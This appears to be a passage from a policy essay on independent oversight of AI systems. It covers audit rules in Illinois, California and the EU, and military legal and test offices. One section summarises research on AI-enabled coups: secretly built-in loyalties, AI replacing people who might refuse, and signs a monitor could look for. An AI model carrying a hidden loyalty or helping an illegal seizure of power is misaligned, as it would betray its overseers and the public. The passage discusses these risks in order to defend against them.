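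The problem affects both people who take part in an AI-supported decision and those who review it later, though they need different skills. A doctor who uses an AI system has to know medicine, while someone who audits the system may have more use for statistics, to detect bias in its recommendations. Laux derives six principles for overseeing both:

- *Justification*: the organisation shows, preferably with tests, that its overseers can do the job.
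- *Periodical mandates*: auditors change from time to time.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide, in case one of them has bad motives.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: no single oversight body has all the authority, and comparable bodies check each other.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: people whom a decision harms can appeal, and overseers may be liable for negligence.
- *Transparency*: the organisation discloses how its oversight works, how well it did in tests, and whether the overseers themselves rely on AI.

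Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure they will make overseers more competent. He accepts that changing auditors regularly may even reduce their competence.

Laux's proposal is conceptual, and some of its principles probably depend on who does the hiring, as rotation did in Gujarat. He also suggests letting oversight providers compete, which could reward skill, but if the developer under review chooses among them, they may compete by being lenient.

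The software company's board already follows some of this advice by testing its monitor and rechecking his grades. But a hospital that suspects a cover-up has nobody to appeal to. The board could let hospitals request a second reading of the logs after an incident, which would bring in people who have no interest in protecting the operator, the monitor or the board. The board would have to limit these requests, since a hospital disputing its bill might use them as a bargaining tool.

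Laux wrote while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and left open whether Article 14 would cover people who review decisions afterwards. The European Parliament wanted systems to allow a thorough investigation after an incident, which would have supported including them. The final article omits that wording and refers to oversight while the system is in use. A monitor who reads the logs weekly would therefore probably not satisfy the Act alone. A deployer can add one, but it still needs someone who can intervene while the system is running.

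### Annual audits in Illinois

US states have gone further than Congress. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement covers companies that develop models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

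The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules do not require the auditor to stay after the yearly audit.

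The ban on result-dependent payment does not cover the most obvious incentive, which is the auditor's wish to be rehired. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years. The developer has to pay for the first audit even if the report is damning, but it can apparently hire another auditor the following year. The first auditor would then lose $8 million in expected fees, even though no payment was conditional on the result. Illinois could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself or by making appointments last several years.

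Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins describe an audit of compliance with the whole law. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower duty to audit compliance with the section on *frontier AI frameworks*. In the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, these are a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Under the narrower reading, the auditor would check whether a company follows its own plan for handling incidents, but might not have to check whether the company reported each serious incident to the state within 72 hours.

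In the report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority, and explain any material departure from the law. A good auditor might find out if managers had overruled a safety team before a release. But the law requires an audit of compliance, so a developer could pass even if its model behaves badly in ways its protocols did not anticipate.

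Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer keeps the full version. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, so embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the fines.

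Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Skadden notes that auditors must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but that few exist because auditing AI developers is so new.

The law also protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. These provisions may matter as much as the audit itself, because auditors, like embedded evaluators, need help from insiders.

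### Who would choose the auditor elsewhere?

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed letting the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give a developer some protection if somebody later sued over harm the model had caused. The state could withdraw approval from an organisation that, for example, lost its independence from the industry. This would have put some distance between developers and their assessors, but a developer could still have sought out the most lenient approved organisation.

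AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits mandated by state law. It also let people report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't determine who hires auditors.

A federal law could eventually replace some of these duties. Under the Illinois law, a developer may comply with a federal standard instead if the state agency finds it substantially equivalent. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would need that finding before developers could use it this way, unless Congress overrode state law.

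The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it. Like the software company's board committee, such a committee could choose the auditor and hear from him without management present. But a company that dislikes its auditor can replace him, and a founder who controls the board may also control the committee.

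In a small group of cases, the EU no longer lets the company choose its assessor. Its 2026 amendments made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the tests to a *notified body*, an organisation officially designated to assess products. This mostly applies to biometric systems. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. The company pays the notified body directly but does not decide whether it gets the next assignment.

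| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the assessor | Inside or visiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Apparently the developer, at least by not renewing | Yearly audit |
| California SB 813, original version | Developer, from a state-approved list | Probably the developer | Developer could go elsewhere; state could withdraw approval | No duty to stay inside |
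| EU assessments under the AI Office | Commission | Provider | Commission | Tests before sale |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No enforceable duty to let anyone in |

Officials from the AI Office may also enter the EU premises of companies the office supervises, copy data, ask staff for explanations and seal records. The office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection. These powers are much stronger than METR's at Anthropic, but an inspector has to know what to look for. The amendments allow, but do not require, an arrangement in which a resident evaluator notices a problem and the AI Office then demands the relevant documents.

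### When the operator is the government

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Yet an operator of such a system can do more damage than one at a bank, and may also command the people meant to supervise the system.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most serious version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems loyal to a few leaders could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, those leaders would no longer need people who might refuse.

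Suppose a president needs 20 unit commanders to surround a parliament, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If the president instead needs only two technicians to instruct a fleet of armed drones, that chance falls to 19%. Real commanders watch each other, so they may all obey or all refuse. But replacing most of them still removes many opportunities for someone to delay the order or warn the public.

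Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two further routes to a coup. A developer could secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that the government later uses, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI capabilities for itself. They admit that such a coup would require AI systems far more capable than those available when they wrote, which makes its probability hard to estimate.

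Some of the paper's proposed remedies concern the AI system. Developers could train it to refuse to help with a coup, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers so that a single hidden loyalty does not control all of it. Other remedies limit the operators, for example by ensuring that no one person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Such a limit requires people who can see who is instructing the systems. Audits for secret loyalties require outsiders who can examine how a model was trained. The paper also recommends that both the executive and the legislature have enough technical expertise to oversee the leading AI projects.

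The monitor has to notice preparations for a coup, because after a successful one there may be no one to report to. The monitor would look for a change in who can command the drones, an order to switch off their legal safeguards, or a secret version of a model that only a few officials can use. Even someone who could not judge the model itself could see much of this in access records. But a state has good reasons to keep military systems secret, and the more people who can inspect them, the more likely a foreign government is to learn how they work.

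The main objection is that a monitor appointed by the same leader as the operator would not check that leader's power. A president planning a coup would choose a loyal monitor, or dismiss one who asked about the drones. A loyal monitor could even help the president by reporting officers who hesitated, much as political officers protected rulers from their own commanders.

The objection is convincing if one person appoints the monitor, receives the reports and can dismiss him. It is less convincing if the legislature, including the opposition, appoints some of the monitors and those monitors can report to it directly. Monitors chosen by the opposition would have a strong reason to look for trouble, and sometimes to exaggerate it. A president could still ignore the rules, as the removal of the inspectors general showed. But locking the monitors out would warn the legislature, courts and army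 while they could still respond.

### Two military offices with some independence

The laws of war already provide for a second professional beside the military commander. Article 82 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available to commanders when necessary. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military lawyers, called judge advocates, do similar work. They can communicate directly with lawyers at higher headquarters, and US law forbids defence officials from interfering with their independent advice.

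A judge advocate does not share in command and can tell a commander that a planned strike would be unlawful. The commander still decides, but takes a personal risk by ignoring legal advice if an investigation follows. The judge advocate's job is also to help the commander, which encourages frank conversation but is different from evaluating the commander for someone else.

AI could make the legal review of targets harder. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour, one lawyer has 36 seconds for each. The lawyer might do better to examine the rules the system uses to select targets, review a sample, and check whether the operators ever reject a recommendation. This would require technical training that legal education does not normally provide.

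The lawyers' independence also has limits. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The law against interference did not protect their jobs. Other military lawyers may have become more cautious about giving unwelcome advice, though nobody has measured this.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more clearly separate from the people whose work the office judges. Congress created the post in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own new weapons. The director, a Senate-confirmed civilian, reports to the defence secretary without needing anyone else's approval and sends Congress an annual report. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why.

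The director approves test plans for the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, can obtain their records and can send observers to tests. Such a programme normally cannot move to full production until the director has reported on whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The defence secretary may then approve production despite a bad report.

Operational tests use ordinary troops in conditions that resemble combat, so they can show whether soldiers accept an AI system's wrong recommendations when they are tired or in a hurry. A laboratory test of the model would miss this. But the observers leave when the test is over, so they do not see how a commander uses the system afterwards, when a software update may have changed its behaviour.

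In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. A separate office that checks the services' own weapons tests will probably duplicate some work, but the second check is valuable because the services want their weapons to pass. With half the staff, the director has to observe fewer tests or spend less time on each, just as the armed forces are adopting more AI.

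Congress had protected the director's reporting line, but the defence secretary could still decide how many people worked for the office. A law that requires a monitor could also set a minimum budget or staff size that only the legislature could lower.
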